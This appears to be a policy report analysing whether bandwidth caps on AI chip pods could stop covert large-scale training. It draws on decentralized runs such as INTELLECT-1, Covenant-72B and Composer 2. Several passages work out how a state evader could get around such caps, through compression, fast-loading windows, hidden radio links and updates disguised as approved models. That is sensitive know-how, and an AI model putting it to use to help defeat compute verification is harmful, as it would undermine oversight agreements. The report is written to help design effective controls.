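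Generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, partly because the team discarded every problem on which all attempts scored the same and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful problems.

The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Scores rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on an instruction-following test. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the loop works over the internet, but weak evidence of how much a model can gain this way.

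### Larger runs in 2026

Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so a better large-scale example is Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor. It is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about 1 trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts. After every training step, the training chips uploaded the parameter changes to cloud storage. Each generating cluster downloaded the changes and used them to rebuild the model, with no direct connection to the training cluster.

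Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. The gain comes from both the reinforcement learning and the additional pre-training Cursor did before it.

The report says each set of changes compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, by Fireworks AI, which ran the generating clusters, gives a higher average for a sample setup, 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model, or 1.98%. The system also sends a complete copy from time to time, so traffic over 50 steps fell by 94% rather than 98%. Updates reached all clusters within a few minutes, which implies links of hundreds of megabits per second.

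A cap would make one of Composer 2's techniques harder to use. In a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences can make the training chips pick different experts from the generating chips. To prevent this, the generating chips sent back a list of the experts they had used for every token in every layer. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's layout, that list would take 464 bytes per token, over 200 times as much as the token itself. A 1 Mb/s link could carry the uncompressed list for only about 270 tokens per second. Dense models don't need such a list.

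### Delivering new parameters at 1 Mb/s

Llama 3.1 405B is 810 GB, so delivering it at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this and would allow occasional fast access for loading models. Without that access, a generating pod that needed a complete copy after every round would get about five copies a year.

But consecutive versions of a model are nearly identical. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the stored numbers don't change in a training step, because they are rounded. The training chips keep a precise copy of each parameter, but the generating chips use BF16, which has only 128 values between 0.5 and 1. A parameter of 0.5 has to grow by about 0.002 before it rounds to the next value. A typical reinforcement learning step changes it by about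 0.000003, so it could take about 650 steps in the same direction before the BF16 value changed.

Sending only the changed numbers and their positions gives the generating chips exactly the same model as a complete copy would. Miahi and Belilovsky used this method over the public internet and cut the average update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 108 MB. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.6 to 1.2% of the numbers changed per step in six more models. The evidence that this saving holds for large models is therefore much stronger than the evidence for compressing gradients or activations at that size.

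The table applies the published ratios to Llama 3.1 405B.

| What each generating pod receives | Reduction | Size | Time at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | none | 810 GB | 75 days |
| Changes, at Fireworks AI's ratio | 50× | 16 GB | 36 hours |
| Changes, at Hu and colleagues' ratios | 60× to 101× | 8 to 13.5 GB | 18 to 30 hours |
| Changes, at Miahi and Belilovsky's ratio | 130× | 6.2 GB | 14 hours |

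Waiting a few steps before each delivery saves more, because many of the same numbers change again. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, fewer than 2% of the numbers had changed after eight steps. Suppose a developer trains Llama for 400 steps, as Miahi and Belilovsky did with their models, and delivers an update after every eight, as in INTELLECT-2. At 36 hours each, the 50 deliveries would take about 74 days, compared with ten years for sending complete copies.

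The cap would still slow this run by a factor of 65. With batches the size of INTELLECT-2's, a pod of 128 H100s could do eight steps in about half an hour and would then wait a day and a half. But the slowdown matters less for a run that would otherwise take about a day, and the developer could use the waiting time to generate more attempts or try harder problems. This estimate combines results from separate experiments on smaller models, and nobody has tested the combination at 405 billion parameters.

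Coarser number formats could shorten the deliveries further. In a 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that 0.61% of the numbers changed per step in BF16 but only 0.07% in FP8. At the FP8 rate, about 265 million of Llama's numbers would change per step. With 5 bytes for each value and its position, an update would take three hours at 1 Mb/s. Jiang and colleagues describe two complications. Some conversions multiply many parameters by a shared scale, so a change in the scale alters all of them. Training also becomes unstable if the generating chips' model differs from the one being trained.

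A developer could instead train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. A common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 1/512 as many numbers as the matrix. At that ratio, an adapter for Llama would take up 1.6 GB and take 3.5 hours to send at 1 Mb/s, even if every number in it changed. Composer 2 was trained without an adapter, so its results don't show how much a model can learn through one.

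### When one training pod is not enough

Adding generating pods doesn't increase how much the training pod uploads, because the training pod can send each update once to an ordinary server, which passes it on to the generating pods. A run that needs several training pods is much harder, because those pods have to combine their updates.

Miahi and Belilovsky tried this with DiLoCo, using four training workers and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They sent only the parts of each pseudo-gradient large enough to change a BF16 number, and used error feedback for the rest. The models learned about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo, and for the largest model, each worker's message shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB.

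At the same ratio, a message for Llama would be about 94 GB and take nearly nine days to upload at 1 Mb/s. Longer intervals between exchanges would help, but beyond eight steps the team found that the attempts became too outdated and made training unstable. Pre-training experiments with DiLoCo have used intervals of 500 steps. A tight cap therefore limits the number of training pods in a reinforcement learning run far more than the number of generating pods.

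### Synthetic data

Developers can also train a model on text generated by another model. The chips generating the text load one finished model, need no updates, and send out the text. Training can happen later or at another site. Prime Intellect has organized a decentralized project of this kind, SYNTHETIC-2.

At 8,000 tokens per second, a pod of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B would generate about 63 billion tokens in three months. About 235 such pods, or 30,000 chips, could produce 14.8 trillion tokens in that time, as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3. Each pod would send only 17 KB/s. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent the pods from serving users.

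However, synthetic text is useful only if someone can train on it, and the interconnect cap still limits that training unless it runs on uncapped chips or inside a single pod. Scher and Thiergart warn that if producing synthetic data ever took up most of the compute used in training, interconnect limits might no longer slow training much.

### The share of training that goes to generation

How much an interconnect cap misses depends on the share of computation that goes to generation, which in reinforcement learning is most of it. Jiang and colleagues put generation at over 70% of the running time when models learn to use tools over many turns. INTELLECT-2 used 4.5 times as much computation for generation as for training, so generation made up 82% of the total. Epoch AI explains that generation takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic because the chips spend much of that time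 waiting for data from their own memory.

No reliable public figure exists for reinforcement learning's share of the computation behind a frontier model. For DeepSeek-V3, everything after pre-training and the extension to longer texts took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours, but that was before reinforcement learning became prominent. If reinforcement learning now takes 10% of the total computation, generation accounts for 7 to 8% of the total, and if it takes half, generation accounts for 35 to 41%. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow as developers move to harder problems, on which fewer attempts succeed. Their company's business depends on decentralized computing, but their reasoning is plausible.

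A cap aimed at pre-training therefore limits reinforcement learning only indirectly, through the size of the training pod and the delivery of updates. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that a pod of 128 H100s could do about 10^24 FLOP of training in three months. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training, other pods could add 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of generation, bringing the total to more than five times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Inspectors would have to count generation for training separately from generation for users to enforce that limit, but the two look almost the same from outside the pod.

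Reinforcement learning also starts from a pre-trained model, so developers could keep improving the models they already had even if a cap stopped all new large pre-training runs.

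## The largest models trained over slow links

Most of the tests so far used small models, stopped early or ran inside one organization. Since late 2024, a few companies have tried to pre-train large language models on scattered chips that exchange data over the ordinary internet. They want to pool more computing power than any single contributor has. None of them is trying to evade a cap, but anyone who was would have to solve much the same problem.

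The table lists the main runs. The FLOP figures assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token, except for Pluralis's model. A dash means no figure was found.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Link speed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 0.5 to 4 Gb/s | DiLoCo, 8-bit messages |
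| Pluralis's 8B model | 2025 | 8 billion | — | 6 × 10^22 or more | 64 chips in four regions | 60 to 350 Mb/s | Pipeline, compressed activations |
| Consilience 40B, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved contributors | — | DeMo |
| Covenant-72B | finished by March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 peers with at least 8 B200s each | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up (as reported) | SparseLoCo |
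| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s | 1,322 Mb/s down, 856 Mb/s up (medians) | Pipeline, compressed activations |

The Pluralis entry is the least certain because Epoch AI gives only a range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP for three models together. Even the low end would imply training a model of this size on 1.25 trillion tokens.

Covenant-72B used the most computation of any training run over slow links known by October 2026. It used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow.

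### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with chips from 30 providers in North America, Europe and Asia. The run started with four servers, grew to 14 and lasted 42 days, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Each server held a full copy of the model and trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. The servers then averaged their pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per number. This cut traffic 400-fold compared with exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step, or 200-fold compared with 16-bit gradients.

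The servers passed their data around a ring, so the slowest connection held up all of them. Internet connections sometimes slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. A background program therefore kept measuring the speed between servers and rearranged the ring to make its slowest connection as fast as possible.

Synchronization took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included and 469 seconds across three continents. These medians amount to about 4%, 14% and 17% of training time, whereas Jaghouar and colleagues report 2 to 10% for communication. With 14 servers, each sent and received about 19 GB per round. Averaged over a whole round on three continents, a server with eight H100s needed about 54 Mb/s each way.

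Slow links were only one source of delay. The run took roughly 93,000 steps, which at 38 minutes per hundred comes to 25 days of computing. Synchronization added at most another five days. The remaining 12 days or so were probably lost to failures, restarts and waiting for new servers, since all the servers paused for 30 to 60 minutes while a new one downloaded the model. Once, 4 of 12 servers dropped out at the same time, and the team reverted to a saved copy of the model.

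### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each update.

Peers trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged pseudo-gradients that SparseLoCo had compressed to about 0.22 bits per parameter. Each peer uploaded its message to a commercial cloud storage service and the others downloaded it from there, so peers never connected directly. To fit the model on eight chips, each peer kept the optimizer's data on them only while training and loaded the leftovers from compression only while preparing a message.

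Because strangers could join, the project needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. A program called Gauntlet applied a peer's update to the model and measured how much the error fell on small samples of the peer's assigned text and of other text. An update that reduced the error more on the other text earned a negative score, since the peer had probably copied it from someone else. At most, the 20 best peers contributed to each round.

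Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, or 5.5% of the time, with each peer limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. A compressed message for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, so each of 20 peers has to download about 37 GB, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The figures would roughly agree if the limit applied separately to each of a peer's eight chips, for a total of 4 Gb/s. Peers may also have transferred some data during the 20 minutes meant for computing.

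Whichever explanation is right, each peer had to average about 240 Mb/s of downloads and about 12 Mb/s of uploads over a whole round. Under Scher and Thiergart's example cap of 1 Mb/s, each round's downloads would take about three and a half days, and the run needed around 5,500 rounds.

### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues tested several of these models under the same conditions, along with three models trained conventionally in data centers. The last column shows each model's average across all seven of their tests.

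| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data center | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
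| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, which took slightly more computation, and came close to LLaMA-2-70B, which took almost twice as much. This is the best evidence so far that a large model can be trained well despite heavy compression and infrequent synchronization. But LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to select much better training text. Covenant-72B also finished its training on a mixture that included instructions, mathematics and code, which improved its results on the harder tests. A conventional run with the same text and computation might have done better still, but nobody has done one at this size. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, and they attribute the remaining differences mainly to data and training recipes rather than to the slow links.

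INTELLECT-1 looks weaker. It trails LLaMA-2-7B on every test, though LLaMA-2-7B was trained with 40% more computation. Although INTELLECT-1 used more computation than the original LLaMA-7B, it lost to that model on HellaSwag (72.3 to 78.2) in Prime Intellect's own tests, while beating it on general knowledge (37.5 to 35.1). Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favorably, about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that needed a similar amount of computation.

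Consilience 40B is the one model in the table that did badly. It scored at the level of random guessing on MMLU and below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, though it was trained with more than three times as much computation. The tested version came from the first run of a project that was still under way, so it may not represent a finished model. Its training method, DeMo, also did poorly in small-scale tests by Sarfi and colleagues. Both comparisons come from developers of a competing method, and it's hard to tell how much DeMo contributed to the poor result.

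### Larger models with little training

Cruz's *Orion-100B* calls its model the largest pre-training run over the open internet, which is true only of the number of parameters. The company Macrocosmos used three copies of the model, each split into 16 pipeline stages with one A100 per stage, and stopped after about two days to save money. By then the model had been trained on 1.1 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the usual amount for its size. Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much computation.

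Orion-100B is still useful evidence about pipelines, because each chip exchanged activations with others over the internet. The company's compression method made those activations 64 times smaller. While training, the chips worked about 65% as fast as they would have in a single data center. Synchronizing the copies, about every ten steps, took another 18% of the total time. The chips were all in five US data centers, with links hundreds of times faster than the example cap. At about 9,000 tokens per second, a full run on 2 trillion tokens would have taken at least seven years. The two-day run was too short to show whether the compression harms the finished model.

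Other recent projects have not changed the record. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, mentions that Pluralis trained another 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of chips, some of them in gaming computers. 0G, the company promoting DiLoCoX, describes that 107-billion-parameter experiment as a demonstration of a training framework and contrasts it with Covenant's downloadable model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) covers plans for a model more than ten times the size of Covenant-72B, but there is no sign that anyone has completed it.

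### Companies that train across several data centers

Frontier companies also train single models at more than one site, usually because it is difficult to find enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training and reserve "decentralised" for runs on chips that a community contributes. They list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as frontier models trained in several data centers. The companies have not published the distances between them.

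These companies join their sites with fast dedicated fiber. SemiAnalysis describes Google connecting a group of campuses in Iowa and Nebraska with high-bandwidth fiber. Three of the campuses are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Kryś and colleagues note that companies could cover much longer distances with the unused fiber-optic cables already buried across the United States. Meta is building a cluster in Ohio called Prometheus that will connect about a million chips in many buildings. Meta has already trained models on the first part of it, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*.

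NVIDIA used Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, to measure how much distance slows training. Training on about 3,000 chips split between two data centers 1,000 km apart was over 96% as fast as training on the same number in one. If those chips and batches were like Meta's for Llama 3.1, each site would have needed to send about 200 Gb/s. Distance by itself therefore slows training very little when the fiber is fast enough, but these runs are not evidence that training works over slow links.

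With enough fiber, the approach could scale much further. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 10 GW training run split among linked data centers. It would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

The distinction may become less clear. Douillard (2026) presents Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to train across distant data centers with less bandwidth. Companies that adopt such methods to save on fiber would also be testing them on larger models than volunteers can train.

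### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. That ratio and Epoch AI's range for the internet runs imply that Grok 4 used up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. No compute estimates were found for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the present gap is unknown. Covenant-72B's compute is still within the range Epoch AI gave for internet runs in 2025, so if frontier runs have kept growing at their earlier rate, the gap is now several thousandfold.

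Epoch AI also found that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But much of that growth came when decentralized runs were very small. From INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest known run grew 8-fold, or about 5-fold a year, no faster than frontier runs. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that 20-fold annual growth will continue.

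Epoch AI seems to have overstated the computing speed of Covenant's network, which it puts at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, a 300th of the speed of the largest data centers. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken only six days. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so the largest data centers were nearly 4,000 times as fast.

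The size of the training run volunteers could manage depends on how many chips they can gather. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as one comparison. At its peak speed, the project could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, although Kryś and colleagues caution that its raw speed would not carry over directly to AI training. Bitcoin mining equipment cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit these networks soon, but that they probably won't gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

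### A state would already have the chips

That forecast is much less reassuring about a government with surplus chips than about volunteers. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 chips at a time and Covenant-72B used about 160, while frontier companies train on more than 100,000. The thousandfold gap in computation comes mostly from the number of chips. A state that had kept 100,000 H100s under an agreement could in principle do 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, over 600 times the computation in Covenant-72B, if the links between its pods allowed it.

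Such a state could pass the agreement's threshold without using more replicas than Covenant did. Twenty pods of 128 H100s, with each chip running as fast as Meta's did, would do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. But each pod would compute about 12 times as fast as one of Covenant's peers, so with the same settings it would have to download nearly 3 Gb/s. Unlike a volunteer run, the state's run wouldn't need Gauntlet to catch cheats, and it wouldn't lose pods whenever their owners found a better use for them.

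Using all 100,000 chips would be a much bigger leap. They would form about 780 pods of 128, each holding one replica, and no published run has trained a frontier-size model with hundreds of replicas. If each replica processed as much text per step as Covenant's peers did, one step would cover about 300 million tokens, five times DeepSeek-V3's batch. Small experiments suggest that results get worse as the number of replicas grows, but they used far fewer than 780.

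Covenant's way of exchanging updates would also break down, because each peer downloads every other peer's message. Beyond about 73 peers, these messages add up to more data than a single uncompressed 16-bit average, and with 780 peers they add up to more than ten times as much. Nobody has tested possible remedies, such as a server that combines the messages first, at anything like this scale.

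## How tight a cap would have to be, and what else it needs

Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an example, a cap of 1 Mb/s around each pod of 128 H100s. Such a pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction to exchange gradients at every step of Llama 3.1 405B's training. They assume that an evader synchronizes 100 times less often, as in DiLoCo, and compresses each message 100-fold. The pod then has to send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow that run by a factor of about 100, they choose a limit of 125 KB/s, which is 1 Mb/s. The limit must also let text through, and it is about 50% above their highest estimate for text, 85 KB/s. They say that a real limit would need extensive advice from AI developers.

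### Stronger assumptions about the evader

Both factors of 100 are rough. The one for synchronization is a cautious reading of early DiLoCo experiments, and the one for compression is based on CocktailSGD's 117-fold compression in fine-tuning. But the first DiLoCo experiment synchronized every 500 steps, and Covenant-72B reports 146-fold compression. Together, these higher figures would reduce the bandwidth the pod needs to 1.8 MB/s, and the example cap would slow training only 14-fold. A run that takes three months on fast links would then take three and a half years instead of 26 years.

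But the ratio of 146 is relative to 32-bit messages. The 131 GB/s figure assumes 16-bit messages, so the ratio that applies is 73. The pod therefore needs 3.6 MB/s, and the slowdown at 1 Mb/s is 29-fold. A compressed update for Llama is about 11 GB, which takes 25 hours to send at that rate, while the 500 steps between exchanges take 52 minutes.

The factor of 500 has no such problem, since it only counts steps, but it comes from a 150-million-parameter model trained with eight replicas. Covenant synchronized every 30 steps. No published run has combined 500 steps between synchronizations with 73-fold compression on a model close to Llama's size. In small-scale tests of SparseLoCo, replicas had to send more of their values when they synchronized less often.

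Downloads are another obstacle, because Covenant's peers download one another's messages, which is impractical with 128 pods. If a central server instead returned one bit per parameter, as in one version of DeMo, each pod would have to download 16 MB/s, and the slowdown would be about 130-fold.

The table compares these cases for a cluster of 128 pods, assuming the pods can compute while they exchange data. The last column shows how fast the whole cluster trains compared with one pod training alone.

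| Assumption | Reduction in traffic | Each pod needs | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s | Cluster's speed, in pods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 16 bits | none | 131 GB/s | 1,000,000× | 0.0001 |
| SparseLoCo's test with 2 billion parameters, uploads only | 1,700× | 77 MB/s | 620× | 0.2 |
| Every 500 steps, 1 bit per parameter returned | 8,000× | 16 MB/s | 130× | 1.0 |
| Scher and Thiergart's example | 10,000× | 13.1 MB/s | 105× | 1.2 |
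| Every 500 steps, 73-fold compression | 36,500× | 3.6 MB/s | 29× | 4.5 |
| Every 500 steps, 146-fold compression | 73,000× | 1.8 MB/s | 14× | 8.9 |

Only the first two rows use methods that someone has tested as a whole, and the ratio in the second row comes from a much smaller model.

### What the margin depends on

Under a fixed cap, an evader can't make up for slow links by adding pods. Suppose all the pods together process D tokens between exchanges and each update takes q bits per parameter. For a model with N parameters, one round takes 6ND FLOP, and a cap of C bits per second stretches it to at least Nq/C seconds. The pods' combined speed is therefore at most

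6 × D × C / q FLOP per second.

With 500 steps at Llama's batch size, D is 8.4 billion tokens. At 0.22 bits per parameter and 1 Mb/s, the maximum is 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the speed of 4.5 pods. A state with 780 pods could train no faster than a state with five, unless it could also use larger batches or longer intervals. At the maximum speed, it could do about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. That exceeds the draft agreement's threshold of 10^24 FLOP but is less than 1/300 of the upper estimate for Grok 4.

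The number of parameters cancels out of this formula, so the cap doesn't constrain larger models any more than smaller ones. It may constrain them less, because larger models seem to tolerate longer intervals and can use larger batches, both of which increase D.

Model size affects how much bandwidth permitted users need. The same pod can process text about 50 times as fast with an 8-billion-parameter model as with Llama 3.1 405B, so it would need roughly 34 Mb/s to stay busy. Raising the cap to that level would also raise the limit on training speed 34-fold. Scher and Thiergart suggest instead giving smaller pods to operators who need high throughput. Four chips running the 8-billion-parameter model would need only about 1 Mb/s.

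Chip speed doesn't appear in the formula either. Faster chips would spend more time waiting, so the cap would slow them by a larger factor. But they process and generate text faster, so their owners would ask for a higher limit. If regulators raised the cap in proportion to chip speed, the maximum training speed would rise by the same factor.

Smaller pods make the cap more effective if the cap shrinks with them. A pod of 16 H100s handles about an eighth as much text as a pod of 128, so regulators could limit it to 125 Kb/s, which would cut the maximum training speed eightfold. But hardware is moving toward larger pods because they run large models more efficiently. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) reports that electrical links limit a scale-up group to one rack of roughly 72 to 144 chips, while optical links could join more than 1,152. A pod of that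 size could do nine times as much training by itself as a pod of 128, even with chips no faster than an H100.

A pod's memory limits the size of the model it can train rather than the speed of training. At 16 bytes per parameter for training and 2 for inference, a pod with 1 TB of memory on its chips could run Llama 3.1 405B but train only a model of about 64 billion parameters. Using the servers' ordinary memory too would raise that to about 250 billion, so a memory cap would have to cover both the servers and the chips. To train anything larger, the evader would have to split the model across pods in a pipeline.

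### Loading models over a fast link

Loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full bandwidth occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

That exception could easily let through more data than the limit does. A 1 Mb/s link carries 21.6 GB in 48 hours, but one copy of Llama is 810 GB, so a pod that loads a copy every 48 hours effectively has an average limit of about 38 Mb/s.

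The length of each opening matters too. If inspectors left the fast connection open for one hour in every 48, pods could train together at full speed about 2% of the time. That alone would limit the slowdown to 48-fold, so the cap would miss its target of a 100-fold slowdown even if it blocked everything else. Pods could also save up their updates and exchange them in full at each opening, about 45 times in three months. The first DiLoCo experiment needed only 128 exchanges, although its replicas trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges and the pods would train alone for about 28,000.

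Regulators should therefore count fast transfers toward a pod's total allowance, measured in bytes rather than hours. A single 400 Gb/s port can load Llama in 16 seconds, so an honest operator doesn't need the fast link open for long. Making the fast link inbound-only would also help, because pods that train together have to send updates out as well as receive them. Inspectors would still need to check that the incoming file is an approved model. Otherwise a pod could send small compressed updates over the slow link and receive the combined result over the fast one, labeled as a new model.

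### Limits that are far too loose

The H800's 2.25-fold cut in NVLink bandwidth is far too small to work as a cap. If a similar rule had also halved the bandwidth of the network ports, a pod of 128 chips would still have 3,200 GB/s each way, 24 times what it needs to exchange uncompressed gradients at every step. A regulator would have to cut bandwidth by a factor of about 50 million to bring the pod from full-speed ports down to 1 Mb/s in total.

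*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security also raised a stricter limit, holding chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an authorized pod. If that meant 1 GB/s for each chip, a pod of 128 would have 128 GB/s, almost enough for ordinary training. If it meant 1 GB/s for the whole pod, an evader could avoid any slowdown by synchronizing every 131 steps, without compression.

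A 2023 executive order on AI, which the US government revoked in January 2025, likewise used network speed to decide which clusters owners had to report. According to Ansari, it covered clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gb/s networking. With DiLoCo and 100 inner steps, a pod of 128 H100s would need only about 10 Gb/s. The 100 Gb/s and 1 GB/s figures both date from a time when networks that slow would have crippled the usual way of training.

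With a 1 Mb/s cap, the difficulty is hidden connections. An evader who needs 13.1 MB/s could get it from a radio link about as fast as a good mobile phone connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They also want regulators to monitor the supply of network equipment, in case a cable that looks slow is secretly fast. They expect these problems to be solvable and think the whole system could be ready in less than two years. Ansari is slightly less optimistic and considers limits in a building's network equipment a near-term possibility, but limits in the chips themselves speculative.

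### What users would lose

A pod-level cap affects users of text models fairly little as long as the pod is large and its internal links are fast. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second over InfiniBand and about 1,200 over the links in Nvidia's newer racks. At those speeds, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would take about five minutes over InfiniBand and 17 seconds over the newer links. An agreement that allowed only InfiniBand inside a pod would rule out the faster service.

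These are theoretical maximums that nobody has measured. Zhao and colleagues assume that computation takes no longer than communication, but in practice long texts often make attention the slowest part. Placing one of V3's 256 experts on each chip would also require twice as many chips as the example pod contains. Smaller pods would need several experts on each chip.

The cap would also prevent operators from moving conversations between pods without reprocessing them. While a model generates text, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at 70 KB per token for V3 and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek processes prompts on one group of chips and generates answers on another, which requires sending the cache between them. For a 10,000-token prompt, the transfer at 1 Mb/s would take an hour and a half with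 V3 and 11 hours with Llama. Operators would have to keep both groups in the same pod, or send the text instead and have the second pod process it again.

Images and video are a bigger problem. A 1 MB image takes eight seconds to send at 1 Mb/s, so the 128 chips together could deliver only about seven images a minute. Ordinary high-definition video needs several megabits per second for a single viewer. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text and having inspectors watch the others more closely. They concede that a cap might still have to block some image and video generation altogether.

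Another of their ideas is to limit uploads and downloads separately, so that users could send images to a model but receive only text. This would also help prevent training. If regulators capped uploads at 20 KB/s, slightly more than a pod running Llama needs for the text it generates, even an evader with 73-fold compression and 500 inner steps could not train faster on any number of joined pods than on one pod alone. Operators could still load models and receive images at full speed. But fast downloads would help reinforcement learning, because an uncapped training cluster could send a new version of the model to every generating pod within minutes instead of many hours.

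### Can regulators keep tightening the cap?

Scher and Thiergart expect training methods to improve but doubt that they will close the gap between gradients and text. They think regulators could keep the cap useful by setting it low at first and revising it as research advances.

The cap can't be lowered much, because 1 Mb/s is already close to what a busy pod needs for text. To lower it further without slowing users, regulators would have to reduce the text traffic. Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress text to less than one bit per token, compared with the 17 bits they assumed. That seems optimistic. A language model's loss also measures how well it can compress text, and the loss of 2.45 that Streaming DiLoCo reached with 1 billion parameters corresponds to about 3.5 bits per token. Better models would compress text somewhat further. At 3.5 bits, the cap could fall about fivefold,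 and pods of 16 chips would allow a further eightfold cut.

Together these changes would tighten the cap 40-fold. An evader with 73-fold compression and 500 inner steps would then get less from any number of joined pods than from a single 16-chip pod. So regulators could offset one large advance in training methods, but probably not several. They would also have to know about each advance, and a state that found a better method in secret would have no reason to publish it.

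In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic and expect interconnect limits to lose their effect quickly. Their main evidence is Streaming DiLoCo, which they describe as needing two orders of magnitude less bandwidth than earlier methods. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs, and would use interconnect limits only alongside controls that track or restrict total computation.

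A hundredfold cut in communication would defeat a limit of 1 GB/s per pod but not one of 1 Mb/s, which is a million times below what ordinary training needs. Their objection therefore applies mainly to loose caps, including those enforced with low-throughput cables, which they mention as a quick method. Their advice to add other limits is sound for strict caps too, because an evader might split a run into parts that each comply and that inspectors would struggle to connect.

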